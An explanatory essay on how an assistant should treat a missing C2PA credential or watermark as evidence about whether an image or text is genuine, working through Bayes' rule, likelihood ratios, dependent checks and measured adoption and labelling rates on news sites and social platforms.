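# How language models should weigh missing provenance as evidence while few sources sign their content

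## What provenance signals record and what a missing one can mean

A provenance signal is a machine-readable sign of where digital content came from. Some signals are signed records that travel with a file, and others are watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the pixels, sound or choice of words. AI assistants now check for these signals when a user asks about a picture. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) describes Google's version, in which a user uploads an image and asks a question such as "Is this AI-generated?", and the Gemini assistant checks for Google's own watermark and adds its own reasoning.

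Suppose a user sends an assistant a photograph of a flooded street, with a caption that names a town and yesterday's date, and asks whether it is real. The assistant runs a tool that looks for a provenance signal and finds none it can read, so the photograph counts as unsigned. Many real photographs are unsigned because only some cameras, editing programs and websites support signing so far, and many fakes are unsigned too. The assistant still has to answer, and its answer depends on how much this result should change its estimate of whether the photograph is real.

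### How a Content Credential works

The main open standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies formed in 2021. It had more than 200 members by the time the US National Security Agency published *Content Credentials* (2025), a guidance sheet written with Australian, Canadian and British agencies. A record in the C2PA format is called a Content Credential.

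The technical specification from C2PA (2026) gives the example of someone taking a picture with a camera that supports the standard. The camera first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as details of the camera, a thumbnail, and perhaps the location. One assertion holds a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the file's bytes. The same bytes always give the same string, and changing a single pixel gives a different one. The camera then lists the assertions in a structure called the claim and signs it with a private key, a number that only the signer should hold. Finally, it embeds the assertions, claim, and signature in the image file.

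To verify a provenance record, a checker recomputes the hash from the picture it received and compares it with the hash in the record. It then tests the signature with the public key that matches the private key used to sign. Finally, it looks at the certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular signer. Web browsers rely on the same kind of certificate to confirm a website's identity (C2PA, 2025). C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it accepts, and a signature that leads back to one of them counts as trusted.

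The signer is normally a device or a program. C2PA explains in its guide for the public that the core standard leaves out the photographer's identity for privacy, although extensions can add it. A credential that passes every test therefore establishes only that a known signer made the statements in it about this exact file, and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since. C2PA says its credentials don't assess whether the statements are true, and signers can err or lie.

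### How a watermark differs

A watermark is part of the image or sound itself. An encoder adds a barely noticeable pattern, and a decoder recovers it later, often after someone has edited the file. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), explains that the pattern usually holds information about origin or at least a reference number for retrieving it. Some systems use that number to find a stored copy of a Content Credential when the file has lost the original.

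OpenAI puts both a signed record and a watermark on the images its tools generate. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why: the signed record carries more detail than the watermark but is less durable, since a screenshot or a change of file format can destroy it.

A text watermark works through word choice. OpenAI's system, textGrain, uses a secret key to tilt the model's random choices between plausible next words, and a detector with the same key tests whether a passage follows that pattern more often than expected by chance. The detector misses many watermarked passages. OpenAI's help page for the system describes a test across the 24 official EU languages, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. It caught 69.0% of watermarked passages in Spanish, the best language, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI later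 strengthened the mark in the weaker languages. Watermarks are even harder to detect in short answers, code and exact factual statements because the model has less freedom in how to word them.

Detectors are also specific to their makers. OpenAI's public tool looks for OpenAI's signals, so it could miss a picture made by another company's image generator. A result of "nothing found" applies only to the tool that was used, and an assistant that reports it should name that tool.

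### Why cameras and AI tools share one system

Content Credentials serve both to vouch for photographs and to label synthetic images, partly because of how the format developed. According to Young and colleagues, a Microsoft Research team first built a prototype to certify authentic news media, so that a viewer could tell whether a report had arrived from its publisher unaltered. That work grew into Content Credentials, and the disclosure of AI-generated content came later.

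There is also a practical reason, since many files belong in both categories. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how to identify what a file is from a single field, the digital source type. One value means that an AI model generated the whole asset, another that an AI model altered or enhanced an existing one, and a third that a human made edits. The vocabulary comes from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, and also has a value for pictures taken with a digital camera or phone. Bray (2025), in slides on photo metadata, gives an example from Google's Pixel 10 phone. An ordinary picture carries the value "computationalCapture", but if the owner removes an object with Magic Eraser, the value changes to one that indicates the use of generative AI.

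A capture credential is a Content Credential indicating that a camera or recorder captured the content. An AI-origin mark is a credential or watermark indicating that an AI tool made or processed it. An unsigned file such as the flood photograph lacks both. The missing capture credential counts somewhat against the picture, but the missing AI-origin mark counts somewhat in its favour.

### Four results that an assistant should keep apart

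| Result | What happened | What may lie behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | The hash matches, the signature holds and the issuer is on the accepted list | A camera, publisher or AI tool signed this exact file |
| Invalid | A record exists but fails a test | Tampering, a harmless edit in a program that does not update the record, or the wrong record |
| None found | The checker looked and found no signal it could read | Nobody signed the file, or the signal got lost on the way |
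| Not checked | No check took place, or it did not finish | No suitable tool, an unsupported file type, a record on a server that did not respond |

C2PA grades a record as Valid when its cryptography checks out, and as Trusted only when the issuer is also on the checker's list. A Valid record from an unlisted issuer is intact, but its grade doesn't establish who issued it.

A result in the "invalid" row is weaker evidence of forgery than the label suggests. According to the specification, when the hash doesn't match, the checker cannot know whether someone modified the file or it picked up the wrong record. A user who crops a photograph in an old program can cause the same failure as a forger.

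Software does not always keep the rows distinct. If a file contains several competing sets of records, the specification requires the checker to treat them all as invalid and then proceed as if it had found none, so a rather suspicious file can be reported as "none found" (PDF files, which can legitimately hold several sets, have their own rule). The documentation of one software library for reading credentials, docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2*, warns that the label "Invalid" may also appear when a developer has switched validation off, so an unchecked file can look like one that failed. A record known to be at a remote address that does not respond gets its own error code, and an assistant that reports this only as "no credentials" leaves out that information.

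"Not checked" is the easiest result to misreport, so it needs the most care. An assistant that can see a picture but has no tool for reading credentials has gained no information about the file's provenance, so it should not change its estimate.

### Innocent reasons for finding nothing

Many authentic photographs never had a credential. The photographer may own an older camera, or a recent one without a signing feature. Even people whose cameras could support signing may not have access to it. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 technical review, mentions a camera maker that planned to offer signing on certain models only to selected media outlets, through a separate upgrade licence.

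Other photographs had a credential and lost it. Taking a screenshot creates a new file without the credential. Converting or resizing a picture can break the credential, and platforms may strip it during upload or download. Watermarks last longer, but according to OpenAI's help page, compression, cropping and added noise can degrade them.

Some sources leave out provenance information on purpose. A credential can contain a time and a place, which helps an editor but can endanger someone filming police violence. C2PA's public guide describes such a case, in which a human rights organisation removes details about the person who filmed before passing the footage on. A more cautious witness might never turn signing on. The NSA and its partners list privacy, commercial confidentiality and technical limits as legitimate reasons for missing provenance, and conclude that its absence "should not automatically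 make media less trustworthy".

These causes affect both honest and deceptive material. A screenshot removes the credential from a ChatGPT image just as it does from a news photograph, and a platform that strips metadata strips it from everything. An innocent explanation for a missing credential is therefore no evidence that the picture is genuine. The weight of a missing credential as evidence depends on how often genuine pictures lack one compared with fakes.

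### Three questions inside "is this real?"

A user who asks whether the flood photograph is real may want to know whether AI was used, whether the caption is accurate, or whether the claim the photograph supports is true. Provenance signals help much more with some of these questions than with others.

An AI-origin mark is direct evidence that AI was used, but not of how extensively. OpenAI states that its signals do not show how much of the content its tools generated or edited. A photograph of a flood can get an AI-origin mark because the phone's owner used AI to erase a litter bin from the foreground, even though the flood is unchanged.

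A picture is genuine if it is what its caption or other presentation says it is. A fabricated item is one that somebody made or altered to pass for something it is not. An AI-made drawing of a flood, openly presented as an illustration, is therefore not fabricated. An old, unaltered photograph of a real flood, presented under yesterday's date, is neither genuine nor fabricated. A trusted timestamp can reveal the false date because it fixes a date by which the file already existed. Checks can still miss other kinds of deception. The World Privacy Forum reports that a media company introduced credential-based checking of videos and later had to correct itself, because a social media user had edited elements of an older, unrelated video into footage the company called verified.

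A signature on an image file cannot settle whether a claim about the image is true. A genuine picture of a flooded street might circulate as proof that a dam failed when in fact a water main burst.

*Where are you from* (Paquin, 2025) proposes that people ask better questions from the start: where a file comes from, how and by whom it was generated, and how it was transformed. Paquin, who also worked on the Microsoft report, compares a credential to a clothing label. The comparison also works for a missing credential, since a shirt without a label could come from anywhere.

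### Prior odds, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

The weight of a missing provenance signal depends on how common missing signals are, and probability theory has a simple rule for calculating it. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?" and advises against any assumption about a file's trustworthiness based purely on its use of credentials. This is a sound warning against snap judgement, but it cannot be right as a general rule. If a news agency signed every photograph it published, and the signatures always reached the reader intact, an unsigned photograph under the agency's name would be very suspicious.

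Take a neighbour who is at home three evenings out of four. Before anyone looks at her house, the odds that she is home are 3 to 1, which is the same as a probability of 75%. These are the prior odds. Now someone notices that her porch light is off. When she is home, the light is off on 40% of evenings; when she is out, it is off on 80%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.5. This is the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if she is home, divided by how probable it is if she is not. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers:

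new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the odds that she is home are 3 × 0.5, or 1.5 to 1. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, so 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. Counting evenings gives the same answer. Out of 100 evenings, she is home on 75, and the light is off on 30 of those. She is out on the other 25, and the light is off on 20 of those. She is therefore home on 30 of the 50 dark evenings.

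Suppose instead that she rarely uses the porch light, so it is off on 98% of her evenings at home and on every evening she is out. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.98, so a dark porch is now almost no evidence that she is out. It lowers the probability that she is home only from 75% to about 74.6%.

The prior odds that the flood photograph is genuine rather than fabricated depend on everything except the provenance check, including who posted it, whether it rained, and whether other people photographed the same street. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a genuine photograph of this kind would reach the assistant with no readable signal, divided by the chance that a fabricated one would. A ratio below 1 should lower the assistant's estimate that the picture is genuine, a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged, and a ratio above 1 should raise it. If AI tools mark their images more reliably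 than cameras sign photographs, and the marks survive, the ratio is above 1 and a missing signal is weak evidence that the photograph is genuine.

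## How to calculate the weight of a missing credential

The likelihood ratio for a missing signal depends on two numbers. Call them g and f. The readable rate of genuine photographs, g, is the share that reach the assistant with a provenance signal it can read, and f is the same share for fabricated ones. A genuine photograph therefore arrives without a readable signal with probability 1 − g, and a fabricated one with probability 1 − f. Dividing one by the other gives

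likelihood ratio of finding nothing = (1 − g) ÷ (1 − f)

The assistant multiplies its prior odds by this number. A missing signal therefore counts against the photograph if g is larger than f, and in its favour if f is larger. If the two are equal, the missing signal changes nothing, even when signals are common. For example, if half of all genuine photographs and half of all fabricated ones carried a readable signal, finding no signal would not change the probability that a photograph is genuine.

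The number of signing cameras in use is a poor guide to g, because uploading and sharing a photograph can remove its signature. If cameras signed 60% of genuine photographs but only a tenth of those signatures remained afterward, g would be 6%.

### How the weight grows as more honest sources sign

Suppose the assistant is 90% confident that the flood photograph is genuine before it runs the check, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. In the simplest case, genuine photographs sometimes carry capture credentials and fabricated ones never carry any signal, so f is 0 and the ratio is 1 − g. If g is 50%, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 81.8%.

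The table gives the probability that the photograph is genuine after the assistant finds nothing, for several values of g. The lowest value of g, 0.22%, is a measured rate, and the others are illustrations. The last column assumes that 30% of fabricated photographs carry a readable AI-origin mark.

| Genuine photographs with a readable signal (g) | Probability if no fakes carry one (f = 0) | Probability if 30% of fakes carry one (f = 30%) |
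| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.22% | 89.98% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| 50% | 81.8% | 86.5% |
| 80% | 64.3% | 72.0% |
| 95% | 31.0% | 39.1% |
| 99% | 8.3% | 11.4% |

With f at 0, raising g from 0% to 50% lowers the probability that an unsigned photograph is genuine by only about 8 percentage points, while raising g from 95% to 99% lowers it by almost 23. For example, if 900 of 1,000 photographs are genuine and half of those carry a signal, the unsigned photographs consist of 450 genuine ones and 100 fabricated ones. When g is 95%, only 45 genuine photographs are unsigned, and at 99% only 9, but the number of unsigned fabricated ones is still 100. The two groups are equal in size when g reaches 88.9%, and beyond that point an unsigned photograph is more likely fabricated than genuine.

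So a missing capture credential is weak evidence during most of partial adoption, and it becomes strong only when nearly every honest photograph is signed. An assistant that still used today's weighting at that point would give a missing credential far too little weight.

These figures apply to a class of photographs and can differ widely between classes at the same moment. A news agency whose signed photographs arrive intact might have a g of 99%, while private phone pictures have a g near zero. The assistant should use the rate for the photograph's claimed source.

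### Marks on AI images pull the other way

A fabricated photograph that carries an AI-origin mark doesn't count as unsigned. If 0.22% of genuine photographs (g) and 30% of fabricated ones (f) carry a credential or mark, the unsigned group contains 898 of the 900 genuine photographs but only 70 of the 100 fabricated ones. A genuine photograph is then about 1.43 times as likely as a fabricated one to be unsigned, and the probability that the flood photograph is genuine rises from 90% to 92.8%. The missing credential is now weak evidence that the photograph is genuine, though f depends partly on deceivers, who can choose tools that add no mark.

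The direction of the update also depends on what the tool looks for. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, describes a service that checks images for OpenAI's own credentials and for a watermark. The credential check returns "not_detected" for any file without a valid OpenAI credential recording the use of AI, even a photograph with a valid credential from a camera maker, though a separate field in the response still describes the camera's record. For that result, g is the share of genuine photographs that carry such an OpenAI credential, which should be small, and f is the share of fabricated ones that do. As long as f is larger than g, "not_detected" counts in a photograph's favour. An assistant that treated the result as a missing capture credential would wrongly count it against the photograph.

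Because 1 − f is never more than 1, the ratio is never lower than 1 − g. A large drop in confidence is therefore justified only when g is large. If only 0.22% of genuine photographs carry a readable signal, finding nothing can lower the estimate from 90% to 89.98% at worst, regardless of what deceivers do.

### A worked example with watermarked text

The same calculation works for writing, using OpenAI's figures for its text watermark, textGrain. Either a person or an AI model wrote the passage, and only AI text carries the watermark, so not finding it favours a human author. OpenAI's original detection rates were 69.0% for Spanish and 42.2% for Romanian, with 1% of unmarked text wrongly flagged.

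Suppose for now that any AI that could have written a given Spanish passage would have watermarked it. The detector finds no watermark in 99% of human passages and 31% of AI passages. Dividing 0.99 by 0.31 gives about 3.2, so this result is about 3.2 times as likely if a human wrote the passage as if an AI did. For Romanian, it is 1.7 times as likely.

If only a tenth of the AI text carries the watermark, then 100 of 1,000 AI passages have it, and the detector misses 31 of those. Of the other 900, it falsely flags 9 and finds nothing in 891. In total it finds nothing in 922 of the 1,000. Dividing 0.99 by 0.922 gives about 1.07, which is almost no evidence.

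Length and editing also change the result. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector caught about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), but 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report and detected 99.9% of watermarked passages of 1,000 tokens. The table applies the same arithmetic to all these rates.

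| Test | Watermarked passages detected | Odds favouring a human if all AI text has the mark | Odds if a tenth has it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 69.0% | 3.2 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 |
| Romanian | 42.2% | 1.7 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 200 tokens | about 80% | 5.0 to 1 | 1.09 to 1 |
| A quarter of the words changed | 17% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |
| 1,000 tokens, rebuilt version | 99.9% | about 1,000 to 1 | 1.11 to 1 |

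In the last row, a nearly perfect detector makes a missing watermark close to conclusive if all AI text carries the mark, but barely informative if only a tenth does. When a share m of AI text carries the mark, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − m), even with a detector that never misses. That limit is 1.11 for a tenth, 2 for a half and 10 for nine-tenths.

Coverage is hard to estimate because each detector needs its own key. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text in the EU and lets business customers elsewhere turn the mark on. Anthropic says that the Claude models it has launched since August 2, 2026 mark their text wherever it offers them, apart from some gaps in platform support. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Anthropic's watermark builds on SynthID-Text, a method Google has used in Gemini since 2024. A textGrain detector cannot read those marks.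 A large majority of AI text could therefore carry some watermark while only a small part carried the one under test.

Many assistants couldn't run the test because OpenAI limits access to its text detector to approved research and academic institutions and similar bodies. For an assistant without access, the right entry is "not checked", and the ratio is 1.

Computer code is a harder case. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text and found that detection on code was close to chance. Dao and colleagues tested the detector they think Google probably uses. After they set its threshold on ordinary web text, it wrongly flagged over a third of unmarked code on average. If a detector flags human code and AI code at about the same rate, the ratio is about 1 whether or not it flags a given piece of code.

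The false alarm rate matters much less when the detector finds no watermark than when it finds one. Dao and colleagues found that their textGrain detector wrongly flagged 1% of text on average across 1,000 possible keys, but more than 2% with some keys. A provider uses one key for everything, so it could have one of the worse keys. If the true rate for Spanish were 2%, the ratio for finding nothing would fall only from 3.19 to 3.16, while the ratio for finding a watermark would halve from 69 to 34.5.

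The probability that a person wrote the passage depends on both these ratios and how common AI text is in the population. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on the mathematics of detecting AI text, gives an example in which the same detector's positive results are right about 16% of the time in one population and 95% in another, only because AI essays are more common in the second. The same applies to negative results. A ratio of 3.2 gives a 97% chance of human authorship in a class where nine in ten essays are human-written, and a 26% chance where one in ten is.

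### Whether a missing signal is evidence at all

The formula shows that a missing credential is usually some evidence about where content came from, even though it isn't proof. Most advice on provenance counts a credential as evidence only when it is present. OpenAI tells developers to treat "not_detected" as an absence of detected evidence and not as proof that a person made the content. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that missing credentials "leave origin unresolved". Both statements are correct, but neither implies that a missing credential is no evidence.

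The same mistake has a long history outside provenance, under the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the slogan is false whenever three conditions hold: the question is still open, the evidence would have been more likely if the hypothesis were true, and the reasoner has taken everything else they know into account. For example, if a genuine photograph is more likely than a fabricated one to carry a readable credential, it must be less likely to lack one, because each photograph's chances of carrying and lacking a credential add up to 1. The likelihood ratio of a missing credential, genuine to fabricated, is therefore below 1.

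The assistant's estimate before the check, 90%, must equal the average of the estimates it would reach after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If finding a credential would raise the estimate, finding none must lower it, or the average would be above 90%. With g at 0.22% and f at 0, the assistant finds a credential on about 2 photographs in 1,000 and becomes certain that they are genuine. For the other 998, its estimate drops to 89.98%, which keeps the average at 90%.

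Stephens's conditions also identify the cases where the slogan is right. Someone who never looked for bear tracks around a cabin can't conclude anything from not having seen any. For the same reason, an unchecked file shouldn't change the estimate. Looking doesn't help either if a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, because clean snow is then equally likely whether or not a bear came by. Similarly, if a photograph is known to have come through a messaging service that strips metadata from every file, g and f are both zero for metadata and the ratio is exactly 1.

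Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) make the same point in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* with Bertrand Russell's example of a teapot orbiting the Sun. The teapot would be too small to see from Earth even if it existed, so failing to see it is not evidence against it. They contrast this with a person who says nothing when their partner accuses them of an affair. Most innocent people would deny the accusation, so silence is informative.

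In the main study of how people interpret silence, 325 participants read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister, who would know the answer, than when it was a junior member of parliament outside the finance department. Similarly, a missing credential should carry more weight when the supposed source had a working way to sign and an obvious reason to use it.

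Logicians call reasoning from a lack of evidence the argument from ignorance, and textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, because the problem is how little they prove, not their form.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, explain what makes an argument from missing evidence stronger. Suppose an office is planning a picnic, and the organiser reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is no evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has replied yet, but it settles the matter if everyone has. Between those extremes, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies. Hahn and colleagues call the completeness of such a record epistemic closure, and for capture credentials the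 adoption rate plays the same role. Few photographs carry credentials today, so a missing one is only weak evidence about a photograph's origin.

Hahn and colleagues also asked 72 students to rate arguments based on records such as train timetables, library catalogues and newspaper archives. On every topic, the students rated arguments from missing information as weaker than arguments from a direct statement, but not worthless. Even the oddest kind, inferring that something exists because no record rules it out, averaged 3.36 on a scale from 0 to 10.

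This difference between positive and negative evidence probably explains much of the simple rule's appeal. Suppose that 5% of genuine photographs and 0.1% of fabricated ones carry a readable capture credential. Starting from even odds, a credential raises the probability that a photograph is genuine to 98%, while a missing one lowers it only from 50% to 48.7%. Someone who treats a credential as strong evidence and ignores its absence will usually be about right.

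Another objection comes from the sciences of the deep past, where researchers rarely expect to find evidence for any particular event. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* criticises the view that absence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected, because geologists appeal to absent evidence even when it wasn't. Brewer argues instead that these appeals are worth making because they help researchers investigate related hypotheses. The formula still holds, since it needs only a difference between the two rates and gives absence a small weight when finding evidence was unlikely. But Brewer's argument suggests a use for a missing credential that barely changes the estimate. It can prompt the assistant to ask whether the sender still has the original file, which might carry a signal that the shared copy lost.

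### When the simple rule is close enough

The simple rule amounts to setting the likelihood ratio to 1, so its error depends on how far the true ratio is from 1. When both rates, f and g, are small, the probability changes by roughly p × (1 − p) × (f − g), where p is the prior probability. With a prior of 90%, p × (1 − p) is 0.09, so a gap of ten percentage points between the rates moves the estimate by about one point.

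Under the exact formula, if g and f are both at most 10%, ignoring a missing signal causes an error of no more than about one percentage point from a prior of 90%. From a prior of 50%, the error can reach 2.6 points, because the same evidence moves an evenly balanced estimate further. Ignoring a missing signal also works when both rates are high but nearly equal, since their effects then cancel out.

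The simple rule of ignoring a missing credential fails in two situations. The first is late adoption, or a single source that signs almost everything, where the rule could leave an assistant 90% confident in a photograph when the correct figure is 8%. The second is widespread marking of AI images. With f at 30% and g near zero, the rule understates the probability by 2.8 points, and the error grows quickly as f rises. If AI-origin marks reached readers on 90% of fabricated images, finding no mark would raise a 90% estimate to about 99%.

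An assistant rarely knows either rate exactly, but it can work with ranges. If g is between 0 and 5% and f is between 0 and 30%, the likelihood ratio is between 0.95 and 1.43, and a 90% estimate moves to between 89.5% and 92.8%. So even without exact rates, the assistant can tell that its confidence should not fall sharply in this example.

### Why two failed checks may count as one

When an assistant runs several checks on one file, it can correctly multiply their likelihood ratios together only if the checks are independent among genuine photographs and also among fabricated ones. This means that, within each group, knowing the result of one check doesn't help predict the result of another. Checks on the same file often aren't independent, because one event can make both fail.

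Suppose an image generator writes both a Content Credential and a plain metadata label into every picture. Half of its pictures reach the assistant as screenshots, which have lost both, and genuine photographs carry neither. If the assistant looks only for the credential, finding nothing has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, in favor of a genuine photograph. Looking only for the label also gives 2. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4, which would raise the probability that a picture is genuine from 50% to 80%. But every generated picture that has lost one has also lost the other, so half of them still show nothing after both checks, and the second check adds no information. The correct ratio is 2, which gives a probability of 67%.

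A watermark is a better second check because it may survive a screenshot, although it isn't fully independent either. Suppose the generator adds a watermark that the detector finds in 95% of original files and 70% of screenshots. A fabricated picture without a credential must be a screenshot, and the detector misses 30% of those. The share of fabricated pictures showing neither signal is therefore 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, and the ratio is 6.7. If the assistant treats the checks as independent, it multiplies 0.5 by the detector's overall miss rate of 17.5% and gets a share of 8.75%, which raises the ratio to 11.4.

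The general method is to multiply the ratio for the first result by the ratio for the second result among items that already gave the first. In the example, these ratios are 2 and 3.3. OpenAI's guide tells developers to read the credential and watermark results "independently". This is good advice for reading the results, but it would be a mistake to take it as permission to multiply ratios calculated separately for each result.

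The same problem arises with several photographs from one person. Suppose a witness posts twenty unsigned pictures of the flood, and 10% of genuine pictures of this kind carry a readable credential while fabricated ones never do. If the 10% arises because one witness in ten owns a signing camera and signs everything, then the twenty unsigned pictures are evidence only that this witness probably lacks such a camera. The ratio for the whole set is still 0.9, which lowers confidence in it from 90% to 89%. Treating the pictures as independent would instead give a ratio of 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.12, and cut confidence to 52%.

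*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), which studies how to combine reports from many AI agents, notes that seemingly independent documents can depend on a common source that nobody recorded, and that a record of origins cannot rule this out. The safest way to account for such hidden shared causes is to run all the checks on the same set of known genuine and fabricated files and count how often each combination of results occurs. An assistant without these counts should let a second failed check move its estimate less than the first did, and not at all if the same screenshot would explain both failures.

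The prior may also already account for the missing credential. If an assistant's 90% comes from experience with similar photographs, almost all of them unsigned, it is already an estimate for unsigned photographs. Applying the ratio to it would count the missing credential twice.

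## How much genuine and fabricated material carries a readable credential

The calculation needs g, the share of genuine items that arrive with a readable signal, and f, the same share for fabricated items. Nobody has measured either directly. Researchers have instead counted credentials on news sites and tracked AI images they generated themselves as the images passed through social media. These studies suggest that g is tiny for most material today and that f depends heavily on which detectors the assistant can use.

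### Credentials on news sites

The best regular count of credentials on published photographs is IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey of news websites. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), a crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each publisher and checks each article's main image for embedded metadata, including Content Credentials. On 1 November 2026, the survey covered 7,350 images from 477 sites in 122 countries, and 0.54% of the images (about 40) had a credential. The share was 0.09% in May and 0.22% in July.

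IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) breaks down the July results by signer. Of 6,845 images, 15 had a credential. OpenAI had signed six of them, IPTC itself four, Adobe three, and the design company Canva two. Two of the 15 failed validation, one because the file had changed after signing and the other because the signer's certificate had expired. No camera maker had signed any of them. Adobe programs can add a record on top of a camera's, so the Adobe-signed images may also contain capture credentials, but the rate of capture credentials in that crawl was still well below 0.22% and may have been zero.

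The difference between these figures hardly affects the assistant's estimate. Even if g were 0.54%, a missing credential would lower a 90% estimate only to 89.95%.

The reason for the low rate matters more. IPTC can't tell from one download whether a publisher stripped a credential or never had one, but ordinary metadata gives a clue. Cameras and photo agencies routinely write details such as the date and photographer's name into their files. Yet 89.3% of the images in the September crawl had no embedded metadata, and IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* shows that the most common field, the creator's name, was present on only 7.1% of images in July. IPTC concludes that publishers and the delivery networks that resize their pictures are discarding the metadata.

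If every news photographer switched to a signing camera and publishers changed nothing, about nine in ten photographs would still arrive with no metadata, so g would be at most about 11%, and a 90% estimate would fall to 88.9%. Publishers show little sign of fixing this. Over the four crawls to September, nine publishers started keeping some metadata and eighteen stopped keeping any.

FotoForensics, a website where people upload pictures to have them examined, provides a different sample. Goedecke, in *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, reports that the site receives about a dozen signed images a week, or roughly 600 of the 900,000 it processes each year (0.07%), and that nearly all the signed ones are AI-generated. The figure is second-hand and Goedecke doesn't explain how the site counted, so it deserves less weight than Metawatch's. Still, both sources show few credentials overall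 and hardly any from cameras.

### Labels on AI content

The evidence on f comes mostly from people who posted AI images and checked whether the platform labelled them. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, did this in 2025 with 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

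Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of generators in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They made 17 files with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms, which labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

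| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Instagram may have improved between March and September, but the two tests used different generators, and 17 uploads are too few to give a precise rate.

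A label is part of the platform's page and a provenance signal is part of the file, so none of these percentages is f. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked their files before uploading them and found machine-readable marks on 15 of the 17. The platforms missed many of those marks. IPTC explains some of the misses in Indicator's March results. Meta's AI tool writes "AI-generated" in an ordinary metadata field, whereas OpenAI and Google put the same statement inside a Content Credential. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary field and LinkedIn only the credential. Pinterest read both, but couldn't handle Google's version of the credential. An Adobe executive also told Indicator that some platforms read credentials for internal purposes and show users nothing.

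A label can also appear where the file has no readable mark. Creators add about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, and YouTube has an internal detection system that doesn't depend only on marks. Platforms also detect more synthetic media than they label. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) finds about 153 million decisions on synthetic media in reports that platforms filed under EU law, of which 1.42 million, or under 1%, involved a label. Platforms mostly removed the content or showed it to fewer people instead.

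What remains in a file after it passes through a platform is a better guide to f. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts where they could and checked them again. The platforms had stripped most of the credentials and ordinary metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect the marks they are designed to find. TikTok was unusual in consistently adding a new credential to files it had labelled.

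So two assistants could get very different results from the same downloaded files. Three of the ten AI tools (Gemini, OpenAI's and Runway's) had added SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. An assistant with access to the right detectors could probably still recognise output from those three, and its f would be about 30% if fabricators used all ten tools equally, which they don't. An assistant that reads only Content Credentials would find almost none except those TikTok added, so its f would be near zero.

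### Where signals start and where they disappear

PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reports that Leica and Nikon introduced the first camera support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. Phones matter more for a photograph of a flooded street, because most bystanders carry phones. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says that Google's Pixel 10 put credentials "into the hands of millions of people". According to Goedecke, in mid-2026 it was still the only phone that signed photographs by default.

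Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* reports that Samsung's Galaxy S25 supports credentials for content that AI generated or edited. An ordinary photograph from this phone is therefore normally unsigned, so the missing credential is no reason to doubt it.

Apple (2026) announced Reference Image, an opt-in feature, in September with the iPhone 18 Pro. At launch it was unavailable in China, and users in the EU could view reference images but not capture them. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the user switches to a separate camera mode, in which the sensor signs the raw data it records. If the user later requests it, Apple's servers check that signature and turn the data into a viewable picture signed by Apple. This reference picture accompanies the normal photograph, which the user can still edit.

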